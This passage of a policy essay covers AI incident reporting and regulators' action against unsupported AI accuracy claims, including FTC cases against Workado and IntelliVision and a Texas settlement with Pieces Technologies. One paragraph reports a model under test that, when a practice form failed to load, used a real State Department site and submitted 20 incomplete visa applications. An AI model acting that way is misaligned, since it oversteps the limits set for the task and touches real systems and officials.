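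Car buyers get the most detail. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes a record for each reported crash, naming the manufacturer and model. But companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was driving in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened. In the data published up to 2025, Tesla routinely had these details withheld. A reader could see that a Tesla had crashed with driver assistance on, but not whether the system steered into something or another driver hit the car from behind.

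Crash counts can also mislead. In the first ten months of reporting, to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers relied on customer complaints. NHTSA did not have the miles driven with each system, so nobody could turn the counts into crash rates. Buyers who want to compare the systems' safeguards may learn more from the driver-assistance ratings.

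The US government began demanding reports from AI companies in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had used a real government website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in two separate months. The department processed none of them.

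The White House's AI task force then told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. At its first formal meeting, the task force put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

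Companies may hesitate to report if their reports could become evidence against them. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials recommended in November that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure. Aviation has a well-tested version of this idea. US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Similar protection could cover AI companies that promptly report their own mistakes, without excusing them from compensating victims or answering for false advertising.

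### What goes unreported

Most problems can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, found that hospitals had reported less than 1% of their medical device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the share today may be much higher, but the study shows that a small number of reports doesn't prove that problems are rare.

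AI adds a difficulty because its failures often look like bad luck. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may never learn that it was visible. In 2025 Boris Babic and co-authors examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety. A report normally describes one event, such as a pump that stopped. If software misses 12% of tumours in one group of patients and 8% in another, someone can find the difference only by comparing many patients, as the studies of Epic's sepsis model did.

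Volunteer databases record some incidents that no law covers, but they rely heavily on news stories. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Wider use of AI, more harmful products and more interest from journalists could each explain part of that rise. The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, and testers could turn many of its entries into test cases. But it will miss cases such as a warehouse applicant who doesn't know that software ranked him.

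### When an advertised score has to be true

A company that advertises a test result takes a legal risk, even if no law required it to publish the result. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Two of its cases concern test results for AI products.

#### Workado

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and, for about a year, charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

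The 98.3% came from a real test on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on that kind of writing and put the results online. The best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC confused the last two figures in a press release. It said that accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", but 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because 53.2% and 95.8% average to the overall accuracy of 74.5%. A student worried about a false accusation needs the figure for human texts, which appears in neither the advertisement nor the press release.

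The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep the test data and methods behind any claim, including records of how it kept training data out of the test, and it had to email subscribers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years but requires no payment. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim like this one, but breaking the order could cost Workado more than $50,000 per violation.

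The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement for Workado to post a statement of its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* contains no such requirement, though its definitions still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them also wanted the detector's effectiveness published on the website. The FTC refused, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The order therefore requires Workado to have good evidence for its claims but gives customers no right to see it.

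#### IntelliVision

IntelliVision made facial recognition software for products such as a home security system that lets people in by scanning their faces. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by photos or videos. It also told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

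Here too, much of the contrary evidence was already public. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which tests facial recognition software and publishes the results. The FTC's *Complaint* points out that the error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of IntelliVision's algorithms ranked among the 100 best on one measure, how often the software fails to match two images of the same person. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variations of those images.

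The final order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how it performs for different groups. According to the FTC, the company must also have competent and reliable testing before making claims about accuracy or lack of bias. A homeowner could have looked up the NIST results without waiting for the FTC, but would have needed to know that IntelliVision made the software in their security system.

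#### Pieces Technologies

Texas brought a similar case with much less public evidence. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", but did not announce a rate of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

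A rate that low is very hard to prove. If a check finds no severe errors, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of summaries checked. Pieces would therefore need to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The rate also depends on which errors count as "severe", so a company could lower it by narrowing the definition.

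The settlement addresses the second problem. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), when Pieces advertises a measurement, the company must explain what it means and how it was calculated. Pieces must also warn customers about known limitations and harmful uses. But it can skip the explanation if an independent auditor supports its claim, so a hospital might get an auditor's approval without learning what counts as severe.

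Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). The settlement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it after one year.

### From accuracy figures to safety incidents

The FTC brought the IntelliVision case under President Biden and finished the Workado case under President Trump, so both administrations were willing to challenge unsupported test claims. But in December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Unlike the Workado case, which was about a false statement by the seller, the Rytr case was about what people might do with a tool.

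In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots and limit children's use of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The orders were for a study, but the FTC can use what it learns in investigations. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the FTC had been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023.

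In October 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Less than two weeks later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. With both the marketing and the internal records, the FTC could check whether a company advertised a safeguard that its own tests had shown to be weak. The subpoenas do not establish that either company did this.

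On the same day as the subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI. Iowa's attorney general said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for younger users, such as parental controls. These cases will be harder to decide than Workado's because a court can compare "98% accurate" with a test result, but must first determine what a reasonable customer would understand by "safe".

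### Does punishing false figures encourage vague ones?

A company can avoid penalties for false accuracy figures by publishing none. US law generally allows vague boasts, known as puffery, on the assumption that customers don't take them literally. Workado's advertisements also called its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry", but the FTC's charge covered only the accuracy claim. Workado can comply with the order by giving no accuracy figure. In its email to subscribers, the company said it hoped they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

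Honest companies may become vaguer too. Suppose the bank reports its 490 correct answers out of 500 as "98% correct" on its info card. The card is voluntary, but the figure is still a factual claim. If a newspaper later tests the chatbot and gets 96.5%, the bank has done nothing wrong, because chance alone could explain the difference. Its lawyers might still have preferred the card to say "highly accurate". Uncertainty about the law makes such vague wording more likely, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for adequate evidence of AI performance are still developing.

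Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, offered a partial answer in the IntelliVision case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he declined to define "bias" and said that equal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. But because IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, he held that the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Under this rule, an ambiguous claim can be riskier than a precise one. The rule works for "zero bias", which customers could reasonably take to mean equal error rates, but it would do little about "we work hard to reduce bias", which is true of almost any company that has tried.

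The stronger remedy is to require a figure and specify how to measure it. US carmakers must put a fuel economy figure on a window label, using the government's test methods. They cannot avoid the risk of a penalty for a false figure by writing "very economical" instead. Carmakers do most of the testing themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency retests some cars. When the agency found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many models, the companies corrected the labels and, in 2014, agreed to pay a $100 million penalty.

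A bank regulator could likewise require banks to run a common test of their AI systems' answers about fees and publish the results every quarter. Omitting or falsifying the results would then break the rules. A bank that followed the method honestly should not face a penalty because a later sample came out slightly worse. The regulator would need to recheck some of the answers itself, since otherwise only the banks would be checking their own results.

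Standard measures have drawbacks. Companies concentrate on what the test measures and may neglect the rest, and Volkswagen showed that a company can design a product around an official test. A regulator may also choose a poor measure and be slow to replace it. For a fast-changing product such as an AI agent, the regulator might do better to start with the Texas approach and let companies choose their own measures as long as they publish the definitions and methods.

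Bias is also harder to standardise than fees because people disagree about what it means. But a regulator could require figures without settling that disagreement. For example, it could make sellers of facial recognition software publish rates of wrong matches and missed matches for each group, and let buyers decide which error matters more for a front door.
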